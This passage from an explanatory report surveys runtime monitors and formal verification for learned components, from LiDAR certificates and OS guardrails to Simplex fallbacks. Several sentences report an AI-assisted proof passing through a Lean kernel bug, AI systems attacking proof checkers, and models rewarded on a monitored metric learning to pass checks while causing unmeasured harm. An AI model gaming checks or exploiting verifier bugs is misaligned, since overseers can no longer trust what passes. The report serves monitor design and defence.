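The proof shows that the code performs the check correctly, but a second argument has to show what passing the check implies about obstacles on the road. Jackson and colleagues conclude that an undetected obstacle can be no taller than the maximum row spacing plus the maximum deviation of a point from its row. This limit is slightly too small. The deviation should be counted twice, because the points in one row can all be too low while those in the row above are all too high. With rows 20 centimetres apart and a permitted deviation of 3 centimetres, the published limit is 23 centimetres, but a box 25 centimetres tall could fit between the rows undetected. The correction is trivial, but the researchers had used an automatic prover only for the lemma about a single line, with up to 99 points, and had argued the step to two dimensions informally.

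The laser beams also fan out from a single sensor. If the lane is 3 metres wide and the stopping distance is 30 metres, beams that just fill the lane at 30 metres cover only its middle metre at 10 metres. Earlier certificates would have covered a car parked outside that metre when it was farther away. But a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb can be in the moving car's path and outside the area that the certificate has to cover.

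Jackson and colleagues list other gaps. The certificate rules out only obstacles that exceed both a minimum width and a minimum height, so a thin pole or a slanted object can go undetected. The monitor treats a paper bag like a rock of the same size. If a bug prevents the controller from producing a good certificate on a clear road, the monitor also intervenes unnecessarily.

The model car did not yet sign its LiDAR points, so its controller could in principle have supplied false ones. In timing tests, signing and checking 100 points took 506 milliseconds with RSA, a common public-key method, which is too slow for a moving car. With a secret shared between the sensor and the monitor, it took 1.4 milliseconds, which is fast enough.

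The LiDAR certificate also takes the position of the lane as given. A separate certificate for lane markings contains a camera image and the proposed lines, and its monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance program, the monitor caught several errors, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. The monitor contains image-processing code that Jackson and colleagues had not verified. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands would be harder to monitor, because it produces no intermediate result, such as a lane line, that could serve as evidence.

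### How simple is "simple enough"?

For years, verified programs stayed small because proofs took so much work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 10,000 lines of code. Its proof took about 200,000 handwritten lines and 25 to 30 person-years. At that rate, 32 lines would take one person about a month, and the three-sample monitor much less. Proving a monitor of that size was always practical, but engineers could rarely prove the operating system, drivers and communication software that it runs on. A fault in that software can stop the monitor or give it wrong data.

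Language models have changed how much human work verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. By comparison, Anthropic says verifying seL4 took 20 person-years. The project with Theorem started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to try to make it crash. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and wrote the proofs, and a separate program called Rocq checked them. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the new version. One bug appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to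 Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs show that the tested programs finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. A monitor also needs a proof that its decisions are correct, because a geofence monitor with its comparison reversed would run without crashing but accept positions outside the fence.

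Google DeepMind proved a stronger kind of property for the Signal messaging app's encryption library. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents, working with people, specified what the code should compute and then wrote 5.3 million lines of proof about the compiled binary. The agents flagged one percent of the code for people to review. A compiler error cannot undermine the proof because it is about the binary itself. The older alternative is a verified compiler such as CompCert, which took six years to prove correct.

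People are also starting to apply the method to the kind of software that monitors protect. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three codebases, produced with almost no human work, and describes real bugs found in a drone autopilot. The number of theorems is little evidence of safety, since the agents also wrote the specifications, but finding the bugs is useful no matter who chose the properties.

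AI can also help keep proofs up to date. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes some memory routines that Ochem had proved seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but the latest version of the proof tool could no longer complete the proof. Ochem, who works for a company that sells such tools, expected the repair to take several days and gave the job to an AI agent. A monitor in service for decades will need such repairs repeatedly.

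### Why AI-written proofs do not restart the regress

A proof written by a language model needs to be checked, because nobody can establish that the model reasons correctly. A conventional program called a proof checker can do this. Each step of a formal proof must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and the checker tests every step against those rules. The proof is a certificate that a complex, untrusted system searches for and a much simpler program checks. This check happens once, before installation, instead of at every decision.

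Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, concluded that a model's hallucinations do no harm when it writes proofs, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Mathematicians now rely on the same kind of checking. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no person could read all of them, but Lean's kernel, a small part of the system, can check them. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

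Kleppmann's further view that it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker turned out to be too optimistic. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they fixed the bug one hour after receiving a report with a short example. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that an independently written checker called nanoda did not have this bug. But Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, which its developers had only recently fixed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three more errors of this kind, found by AI systems that deliberately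 attacked the kernel.

An ordinary mistake in a proof is unlikely to trigger a bug in the proof checker. A model rewarded for every accepted proof is a greater concern, because it may try millions of variations and keep whatever passes. Engineers can run several independent checkers and recheck old proofs after each bug fix. The checkers are still conventional programs that people can read and repair, so the chain of checks can end with them.

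### Judging the specification

A proof checker only checks a program against its specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work moves to the specification, the model of the surroundings and the assumptions. Their company sells verification, but other projects support their argument. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that people may have to read a thousand lines of formal statements to confirm what a proof about one cryptographic protocol means. So whether a monitor is "simple enough" now depends less on the length of its code than on whether people can read its specification and compare it with the safety claim. The specification for the three-sample monitor takes one sentence, and the one for the LiDAR certificate takes less than a page.

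The person who checks the specification should not be the person who wrote the program. A developer who thinks deviations are measured in feet when they are in metres will put the same error into the specification and the code, and the proof will still succeed. If one group writes the specification from the safety claim without seeing the code, and another group writes the code, the proof will fail wherever the two groups understood the claim differently. Using two language models instead of two groups of people is a weaker check, because models tend to share blind spots. Even two groups of people can't catch an error in the safety claim itself, because both work from it.

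Outsiders have found mismatches between a formal proof and its written description that the proof's developers missed. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code proves the result differently from the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof is sound. A monitor could similarly have a valid proof but a manual that describes a different program.

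The running code can also differ from the version that was proved correct. Anthropic and its partners built FlashProve, which generates cryptographic evidence that a particular language model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes two programs that check this evidence, a slow one tied to the Lean proof and a fast one in C++ for daily use. They agreed on every test, but the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean proof and the running code all match, and asks people to compare them. Monitor developers can likewise check a fast monitor against a slow, proved version.

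Independent testing is still worthwhile after a proof. An experiment on kirancodes.me had Claude attack a file-compression program that had been proved correct in Lean. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up early because it knew the code was verified. Sixteen sets of fuzz tests ran in parallel overnight. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the finding that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code but revealed two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

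## Monitoring the quality of results

To check a decision, a monitor needs a standard for what counts as right, and often none is available when the decision is due. For example, when a cache (a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data) is full, a component has to choose an item to remove. The best choice is the item that the computer won't need for the longest time, which depends on future requests. But a short program can later measure the hit rate, the share of requests whose data was in the cache. The hit rate is a quality measure, a number computed from the results of the component's decisions. A conventional monitor can switch to a simpler rule when the hit rate falls below a limit, without judging any single decision.

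*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such result-focused monitoring from cause-focused monitoring, which looks for changes in the inputs that might make a component fail. In one example, a website uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and page visits by younger users suddenly drop. An advertising campaign for older shoppers may have temporarily shifted the traffic, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may also have changed how younger users behave, or a fault may have corrupted the data. An alarm on the inputs looks the same in all three cases. A quality measure shows whether the predictions have become worse, but engineers still have to find out why.

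### Choosing a measure and its limit

*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) studies a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, and a controller steers by that estimate. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. The quality measure is the actual distance minus 5 metres, so any value of zero or more is a violation.

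This measure is based directly on the harm that the requirement should prevent. The network's average error on its images would be a poorer measure, because small errors in the same direction can take the aircraft off the runway, while larger errors that cancel out may have no effect on its path.

As with the geofence monitor, the data must not come from the component itself. The actual distance comes from GPS positions, so a wrong estimate by the network cannot hide a violation.

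The measure also has to respond before poor decisions cause damage. A busy server handles 1,000 cache requests in about a second, but a bank may wait years to learn whether 1,000 borrowers repay their loans.

Finally, engineers need a reason for the limit they choose. Sharifi and colleagues also studied a simulated car, for which a limit of 5 metres leaves less than half a metre between the car and the edge of the track. When the harm is lost time or money, engineers can calculate the break-even point. As an invented example, suppose a learned predictor saves 10 microseconds per request before counting its mistakes, and each mistake adds 200 microseconds. The predictor stops saving time when it makes mistakes on 10/200, or 5 percent, of requests. Without such a calculation, a limit set just below the usual value shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters.

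### The 2005 Airbus A340 fuel incident

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one of its four engines and almost lost a second, although it had plenty of fuel on board. The incident shows which properties are worth monitoring, even though the fuel system had no machine-learned components.

Each engine draws fuel from its own inner wing tank. Two control computers, one in command and one on standby, keep these tanks filled from the centre, tail and outer wing tanks. Barnett (2007), in *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007*, the official British investigation, reconstructed what happened to the tank that feeds engine 1:

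| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:34 | Automatic transfers stop |
| 19:41 | Tank 1 falls below its normal minimum of 17,200 kg; first transfer warning due |
| 02:58 | Tank 1 reaches 1,000 kg; low-fuel warning due |
| 03:29 | Engine 1 fails |

The pilots received none of the fuel warnings. When engine 4 began to lose power a few minutes after engine 1, the captain opened the valves that connect the tanks, and the engine recovered. The aircraft landed in Amsterdam on three engines. More than 5 tonnes of fuel had stayed in the centre tank and about 6 tonnes in the tail.

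Both control computers had correctly calculated which valves should open and when. The commands did not reach the valves, most probably because the active computer's outputs had failed, and the standby computer did not take over. A monitor that checked those calculations would have detected no error.

Littlewood and Rushby use this example to argue against monitoring the requirements of individual components. Critical software usually meets those requirements, and the mistakes are often in the requirements themselves. They want monitors to check claims from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe. For a fuel system, one such claim is that the fuel stays properly distributed among the tanks. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever tank 1 holds less than 17,200 kilograms while the centre tank still contains fuel.

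That alarm would have come at 19:41, almost eight hours before the engine failed. Setting the limit 500 kilograms lower, to avoid false alarms while a valve opens, would have delayed the alarm by only about 15 minutes, because Tank 1 was losing about 35 kilograms a minute.

The A340 did have this check, but it ran inside the control computers and could send its warning only through their outputs, which had failed. A separate device had a working connection to the warning system but monitored only whether a tank was nearly empty. Its signal would have come less than half an hour before the engine failed, and the warning system discarded it because it accepted that signal only if both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the control computers had more sensor data. The aircraft therefore needed the distribution check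 in the separate device, which had to be able to raise the alarm on its own. Such a check would still depend on the fuel gauges, which the control computers also use.

The investigators asked Airbus to let the separate device always trigger the low-fuel warning. The CAA's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* also records a recommendation that the US regulator require low-fuel warnings that are independent of both the fuel control and the fuel gauges.

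The pilots' own quality measure was the total fuel on board, which matched the plan throughout the flight because no fuel had leaked. After the transfers stopped, they opened the page showing the separate tanks six times, for about 12 seconds at most. Nobody required them to check how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. To notice the fault, they would have had to write down each tank's contents and compare them with the previous reading.

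### Guardrails for learned operating-system policies

An operating system decides which program runs next, which data stays in memory and how fast to send data over a network. Researchers have trained models to make many of these decisions, and the models often do better than hand-written rules on average, but they can fail badly when the workload changes. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes "guardrails", short rules that a compiler turns into conventional monitors.

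A guardrail has a trigger, a rule and one or more actions. The trigger determines when the monitor evaluates the rule, either at fixed intervals or whenever the system calls a particular function. The rule is a condition that should hold, such as a delay of at most 20 milliseconds. Because the trigger is separate from the rule, if a condition takes a lot of computation to check, developers can check it less often without rewriting it.

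Saxena and colleagues list six kinds of property that a rule can cover:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the training data | The range and quartiles of each input match those seen in training |
| Similar inputs lead to similar outputs | Measurement noise does not cause large changes in network speed |
| Outputs are legal | The model allocates no more memory than the machine has |
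| Decisions are good enough | A cache gets more hits than it would by removing items at random |
| The model is worth its cost | Running the model takes less time than its decisions save |
| System-wide goals hold | No program that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds |

Only the last three depend on quality measures. The first concerns causes, and the next two concern the outputs themselves.

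When a rule fails, the guardrail can record the inputs and the system's state for later analysis, replace the model with a known rule, request retraining on newer data, or free resources by lowering the priority of other programs or even stopping them. Recording alone does not correct anything, so Saxena and colleagues reserve it for early warnings. Replacement is often easy because most systems keep the old rule, which needs little history and can take over at once. The researchers would run retraining separately and protect it from malicious programs that might trigger it repeatedly.

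The monitors run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, as kernel modules or eBPF programs. eBPF lets Linux load small programs into a running kernel after checking each one for unsafe memory access and endless loops. Many rules need data from several parts of the kernel. For example, a rule about the average delay of a memory operation over ten seconds needs measurements from every place in the code where that operation can occur. Guardrails therefore use a shared store, where any part of the kernel can save a named value and any monitor can read it.

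The worked example is LinnOS, a model that predicts whether a request to a solid-state drive will be fast or slow. If the prediction is "slow", the system cancels the request and sends it to another drive with a copy of the data. A "false submit" is a request that the model predicted would be fast but that turned out slow. The guardrail amounts to this:

```
every second:
    if false_submit_rate > 0.05:
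        ml_enabled = false
```

In the published graph, the average delay falls after the guardrail switches the model off. Saxena and colleagues give no figures for false alarms or monitoring overhead, and they do not explain why the limit is 5 percent. They suggest that developers could start with loose limits and have the system tighten them automatically based on its behaviour. This would save work, but limits learned from past behaviour reflect the system's usual performance, which may not be acceptable.

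Slides by Saxena and colleagues also show two changes to LinnOS itself. LinnOS has to save the false-submit rate to the shared store, and it has to read the switch before using a prediction. If it stops saving the rate, the monitor keeps reading the last saved value, so that value needs a time stamp, like the drone's samples. If it doesn't read the switch, the alarm has no effect.

Guardrails can also interfere with one another, a problem Saxena and colleagues leave open. One might switch a model off because it makes mistakes too often, while another switches it back on because the old rule is too slow. The system would then alternate between the model and the old rule.

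SIGOPS's *LDOS*, a later article by the same research project, keeps guardrails as part of a plan for an operating system built around learned decisions. It notes that a wrong decision deep inside an operating system is harder to detect than a chatbot's wrong answer, which a person can often recognise. The project has also used formal verifiers during training to steer network controllers away from poor decisions. This reduces failures but depends on a model of the system, and Saxena and colleagues argue that monitoring is still necessary because the model differs from the real system.

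Two other projects from 2026 cover parts of the proposal. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* presents a compiler that turns written security policies into finite-state monitors, and then into eBPF programs. The researchers proved that each monitor matches its policy. The compiler also rejects policies that the kernel could observe but not enforce. They tested it on seven cases drawn from real attacks, not on learned components, but guardrails need the same kind of translation.

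*AKTS* (2026) lets a language-model agent choose among scheduling policies that the kernel has checked in advance. The researchers simulated a faulty choice by selecting a slot that contained no policy. All 60,217 calls went to the system's default method, and nothing crashed. An agent can still choose a valid policy at the wrong time. The policy designed for fast responses achieved 91 percent of the bulk-work policy's throughput, and detecting that loss would require a quality measure.

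### Thresholds and windows

A quality measure varies by chance even when nothing is wrong, so engineers have to choose how much data to collect and how far the measure may fall before the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose a learned component manages a cache with a normal hit rate of 90 percent, and each request hits or misses independently of the others. The monitor counts hits in windows of 1,000 requests and raises an alarm if there are fewer than 870.

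A healthy window has 900 hits on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5. The alarm limit is therefore a little over three standard deviations below the average, and under the binomial distribution about 1 healthy window in 1,030 triggers a false alarm. If the hit rate falls to 85 percent, a single window triggers the alarm about 96 percent of the time.

At 1,000 requests a second, one false alarm in 1,030 windows means one every 17 minutes. If the monitor waits for two low windows in a row, it raises a false alarm about once every 12 days, and the first two windows after a fall to 85 percent still trigger it 92 percent of the time.

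Real requests are rarely independent. A program that reads through a large file can cause hundreds of misses in a row. If requests came in groups of ten that all hit or all missed, about one healthy window in eight would fall below the limit. Engineers should therefore set the limit from recorded traffic rather than from the binomial formula alone.

The workload can also change so much that no component could keep the hit rate up, for example when a program reads every item only once. The alarm is then little evidence about the component's quality, and the fallback would do no better. The guardrail that compares the cache with random removal avoids this problem. The monitor can keep a list of the items that random removal would have left in the cache, without storing their data, and count how many requests would have been hits. Because a hard workload lowers both hit rates, a drop in only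 the component's hit rate points to poor decisions.

Suppose that one decision in 1,000 is disastrous because it removes data that an emergency program needs within a millisecond. If each such decision causes one extra miss, the hit rate falls from 90 to 89.9 percent, and the alarm remains rare, at about 1 window in 700. To detect that difference as reliably as the fall to 85 percent, with the same rate of false alarms per window, the monitor would need a window of about 2.1 million requests, during which the component would make about 2,100 disastrous decisions. Because average quality is the wrong measure for this danger, the monitor needs a separate rule for the emergency program, such as an alarm after a single late response.

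### Tests that accumulate evidence

A fixed window also delays detection, because the monitor normally waits for the window to end even if every request misses. Checking the running hit rate after each request would catch problems sooner, but each extra check is another chance for a false alarm.

Statisticians have a way to check continuously without this problem, and one can think of it as a series of bets. The monitor starts with an evidence value of 1 and bets against the claim that the cache misses at most 10 percent of requests. It multiplies the evidence after each request by

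1 + λ(m − 0.1),

where m is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, a miss multiplies the evidence by 1.45 and a hit by 0.95. If the miss rate really is 10 percent, the average factor is 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1, so the bets are fair.

A gambler who starts with 1 dollar and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000 dollars. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 1,000 dollars would finish with more than 1 dollar on average, so the bets would not be fair. In the same way, a monitor that raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1,000 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever giving a false alarm, no matter how often it checks. The general rule, Ville's inequality, is that an alarm threshold of 1/α gives a false-alarm probability of at most α. This guarantee requires the miss probability to stay at or below 10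 percent whatever happened on previous requests, so it may not hold when misses come in bursts.

If every request misses from the start, the alarm comes after 19 requests. If the hit rate is 85 percent from the start, it typically comes after about 570. But the monitor's value shrinks during a long healthy period. After 10,000 healthy requests, it is typically so small that the monitor needs about 8,000 more requests to detect a fall to 85 percent. Restarting from 1 at intervals solves this, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. With a restart every 1,000 requests, the limit on false alarms is about as high as the rate for the fixed window, and the monitor's remaining advantage over the window is a faster response to severe failures.

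*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to robots and other moving systems. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state of the system a danger score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If so, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting score, by the same argument as for the gambler. For example, a starting score of 0.05 guarantees at least a 95 percent chance of staying safe.

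A trained B may satisfy the third condition on the training data but violate it in use. The monitor accumulates evidence against that condition. At each step, it multiplies the evidence by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in the score during that step. It sets λ before each step from recent changes, to roughly their sum divided by the sum of their squares, with older changes counting less. While the score has been falling, λ is zero, so the evidence does not shrink. An upper limit on λ keeps the evidence from becoming negative. The evidence restarts at 1 with each run, and the false-alarm limit applies to each run separately.

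The alarm threshold can also change during a run. A "patient" monitor requires more evidence to raise an alarm early on and keeps the original limit on false alarms. An "impatient" monitor starts with a lower threshold and has a weaker limit on false alarms.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that a pretrained model controlled from camera images and written instructions. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the model's movement commands or pushing the hand with a constant force, and counted how often the arm left a permitted box. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its brakes. The last column follows from their formula, with α = 0.1 and runs of 300 steps:

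| Monitor | Faulty runs that left the box | Limit on false alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 of 180 | – |
| Patient | 65 of 180 | 10% |
| Constant threshold | 40 of 180 | 10% |
| Impatient | 19 of 180 | 27% |

The most effective setting thus has a fairly weak guarantee, although it raised no alarms in runs without a fault. Most of the remaining failures were fast, and in some the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. Stopping the arm also did not help the robot complete its tasks. It completed 10 of the 180 tasks with the impatient monitor and 12 without any monitor.

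An alarm means that the certificate no longer fits the system's behaviour, not that an accident is about to happen. In one simulated system, 47 percent of runs raised an alarm and none became unsafe. A run can also become unsafe without an alarm, and a run without an alarm does not prove that the certificate is valid. The test is a few lines of arithmetic that engineers could verify, but the number it tests comes from a learned function.

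### Forecasting a safety measure

A monitor that raises the alarm only once the aircraft is 5 metres from the centreline is too late to prevent the violation. Sharifi and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to predict the distance up to three seconds ahead, about the time a person needs to take over. Their inputs are past distances, the steering network's recent outputs, and conditions such as cloud cover and the sun's angle. They predict a range of possible distances, and the monitor can use either the middle of the range or a pessimistic value that the true distance should exceed only once in 200 cases.

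They also set a requirement for the aircraft's heading. The best of their four forecasters achieved the following:

| Requirement | Value used | Violations predicted | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Middle | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Distance | Pessimistic | Almost 100% | 92.4% |
| Heading | Middle | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Heading | Pessimistic | 93.2% | 30.8% |

For heading, the pessimistic forecast still missed about 7 percent of violations, and more than two thirds of its warnings were false. The results for distance look much better. The published figures imply about 49,000 violations in the test data, counted in one-second steps, compared with about 4,000 false warnings. But violations should be rare in normal operation, so false warnings at the same rate could easily outnumber real ones.

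The forecaster warns earlier, but it is also learned, and like the satellite's watchdog it may fail in conditions missing from its simulations. A conventional program can also predict the aircraft's position. If the aircraft is 4 metres from the centreline and drifting outwards at half a metre per second, it will be 5.5 metres away in three seconds. All four forecasters in the comparison were neural networks, so the experiment does not show how much they improve on this calculation.

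Engineers can use the forecast for early warnings and keep a conventional limit on the measured distance as the last check. That limit has to be tighter than 5 metres to leave time for a response. A 3-metre limit leaves four seconds with the same drift, but it also stops some aircraft that would have corrected themselves.

### What quality measures miss

An average can hide a failure that affects only a few people. If 1 percent of a cache's users lost all its benefit, the overall hit rate would fall from 90 to 89.1 percent, well above the alarm limit of 87 percent. For this reason, Leest and colleagues recommend measuring subgroups separately. But with 100 equal groups, each group takes 100 times as long to fill a window of 1,000 requests. If each group has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,030, about one round of checks in 11 will contain at least one false alarm. When there are too many alarms,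 people stop investigating them, which practitioners call alert fatigue.

Some results arrive too late to be the only check on a model. A model that approves loans may make poor decisions for years before enough borrowers default to reveal the problem. Engineers can use an earlier sign, such as a missed first payment, but some borrowers who miss that payment later repay in full, and some who pay regularly for years eventually default. Engineers therefore need to check the earlier sign against final results as they arrive.

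A measure also misses any harm that nobody chose to count. For example, a scheduler can achieve excellent throughput by never running a particular slow program. The guardrail proposal's rule on waiting times would catch this, but only because its designers thought of starvation.

A component may pass a check without producing the intended result. The LinnOS guardrail counts requests that the model wrongly predicted would be fast. A model that always predicted "slow" would never make that mistake. It would pass the check while the system cancelled every request and sent it to another drive. A second limit, on the share of cancelled requests, would catch this failure.

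Training makes such failures more likely if it rewards the same number that the monitor checks. Saxena and colleagues suggest deriving the monitor's measure automatically from the model's reward function, the formula that scores its decisions during training. This saves developers work, and it can detect a model that no longer performs as well as it did in training. But the monitor will then miss any harm that the reward leaves out, and the model has learned to score well regardless of that harm. At least one measure should therefore come from the safety claim and play no part in training.

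## Checking a physical action and switching to a fallback

A quality measure depends on results, and the first bad result of a car's or drone's decision may be a crash. A monitor for physical actions therefore has to intervene while a fallback can still prevent harm. Because vehicles have inertia, the last chance to do so can come well before anything looks wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no controller can prevent the crash.

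### The Simplex architecture

Many monitors of this kind follow a pattern called the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while a system was running. The architecture has three parts. The advanced controller, here the learned component, performs well but is unverified. The baseline controller is simple and verified, and serves as the fallback. The decision module, which is the monitor, selects which of the two controls the machine at each step.

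The fallback does not have to do the advanced controller's job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. A fallback that can only brake a car to a stop will not get it to its destination, but braking is far easier to verify than driving through traffic.

The fallback can guarantee safety only if it takes over early enough. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state the condition exactly. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the machine carries out command a in state s, and let β(s) be the fallback's command in state s. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states such that

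- R contains no unsafe state;
- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

From any state in R, the fallback can therefore keep the machine safe indefinitely. The monitor must switch to the fallback whenever the advanced controller's command a would take the machine out of R, that is, when f(s, a) is not in R. It may also switch earlier.

The proof is short. Suppose the machine starts in R. At each step, the monitor lets the advanced controller's command through if it would keep the machine in R. Otherwise, the monitor discards it and the fallback issues a command that keeps the machine in R. The machine therefore never leaves R, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The argument holds even if the advanced controller outputs random numbers, but it assumes that the monitor has the correct current state and that f accurately describes how the machine moves.

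The definition of the recoverable region R includes the fallback's command β, so the alarm limit depends on the fallback as well as the danger. If engineers replace the fallback, both R and the limit change. A cautious or weak fallback has a small recoverable region, so the monitor has to interrupt the learned component more often.

Phan and colleagues list three ways to test whether a command would leave the region. The simplest is to shrink R by the farthest the state can move in one step, and to switch to the fallback as soon as the machine leaves the smaller region. This test doesn't depend on the command, so it also stops harmless ones. The monitor can instead simulate the command for one step and check that the next state is in R. If the machine's motion is uncertain, it can use reachability analysis, as the racing car's monitor does, to check that every possible next state is in R.

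### A stopping-distance check

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at v = 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres per hour. The fallback brakes at a = 6 metres per second squared, and t = 0.3 seconds pass between the distance measurement and the start of braking. To stop in time, the car needs

vt + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.3 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 4.5 + 18.75 = 23.25 metres.

The first term is the distance the car covers during the delay. The second is the braking distance. The car takes v/a = 2.5 seconds to stop, at an average speed of 7.5 metres per second. The monitor has to start the fallback before the remaining distance drops below 23.25 metres.

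If the delay grows by another 0.1 seconds, perhaps because a new program shares the processor, the car travels 1.5 metres further before braking, and the limit needs to rise to 24.75 metres. If nobody changes the limit, the car starts braking 1.5 metres too late and hits the obstacle at √(2 × 6 × 1.5), or about 4.2 metres per second. That is more than a quarter of its original speed, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

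The time between checks matters as well. If the monitor checks ten times a second and measures 24 metres, the car is still within the limit. At the next check, the distance is 22.5 metres and the car can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to calculate where the car will be at the next check, which again adds 1.5 metres. It also has to allow for the worst command that the learned controller might give during the delay:

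| Change to the original example | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 23.25 m |
| Delay of 0.4 seconds | 24.75 m |
| Car accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 25.7 m |
| Wet road halves the braking | 42 m |
| Fallback brakes gently, at 1.5 m/s² | 79.5 m |
| Speed of 30 m/s | 84 m |

A bus with standing passengers might use the gentle fallback, because they could fall if it braked hard. At the same speed as the car and with the same obstacle ahead, the bus's monitor has to intervene more than three times as far away. Engineers also have to choose which road surface to assume. A limit for dry roads is unsafe in rain, but assuming a wet road makes the monitor interrupt the controller needlessly when the road is dry.

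### Returning control to the learned component

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed disabled after an alarm until a person re-enabled it. This is safe, but a delivery robot that stops at its first mistake and waits for help isn't very useful. If the monitor instead re-enables the advanced controller as soon as its next command is acceptable, control may switch between the two controllers several times a second, which engineers call chattering.

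Phan and colleagues avoid chattering by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. In one experiment, a simulated rover had 32 distance sensors, a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and braking of 1.6 metres per second squared. It had to be able to stop 20 centimetres from any obstacle, plus 1 centimetre to allow for anything protruding between two sensors. Its braking distance at top speed is also 20 centimetres, so at that speed the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the nearest reading below 41 centimetres. The fallback stops the rover, turns it to a clear heading and drives until the nearest reading is at least 81 centimetres, when the monitor returns control. The second limit is 40 centimetres above the first, which is the distance the rover covers in five steps at top speed. A poor choice of the second limit can cause chattering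 but not a collision, because the monitor still checks every command after it returns control.

Neural Simplex also retrains the learned controller while the fallback drives. The network continues to propose commands, which the rover does not carry out. A simulation calculates where each command would have led, and the training penalises those that would have left the recoverable region. In 10,000 runs, the fallback took over in 456, which provided about 71,000 updates to the network. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without a monitor from 1,000 random starting positions:

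| Outcome | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed a command that would have triggered the fallback | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Three million more samples of the original training helped less than these 71,000 updates, which focused on situations the rover faced after the controller made mistakes.

In a simulated pole-balancing task, the researchers also trained networks without penalties, replacing every unrecoverable command and letting the network learn only from the replacements. These networks output an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never did.

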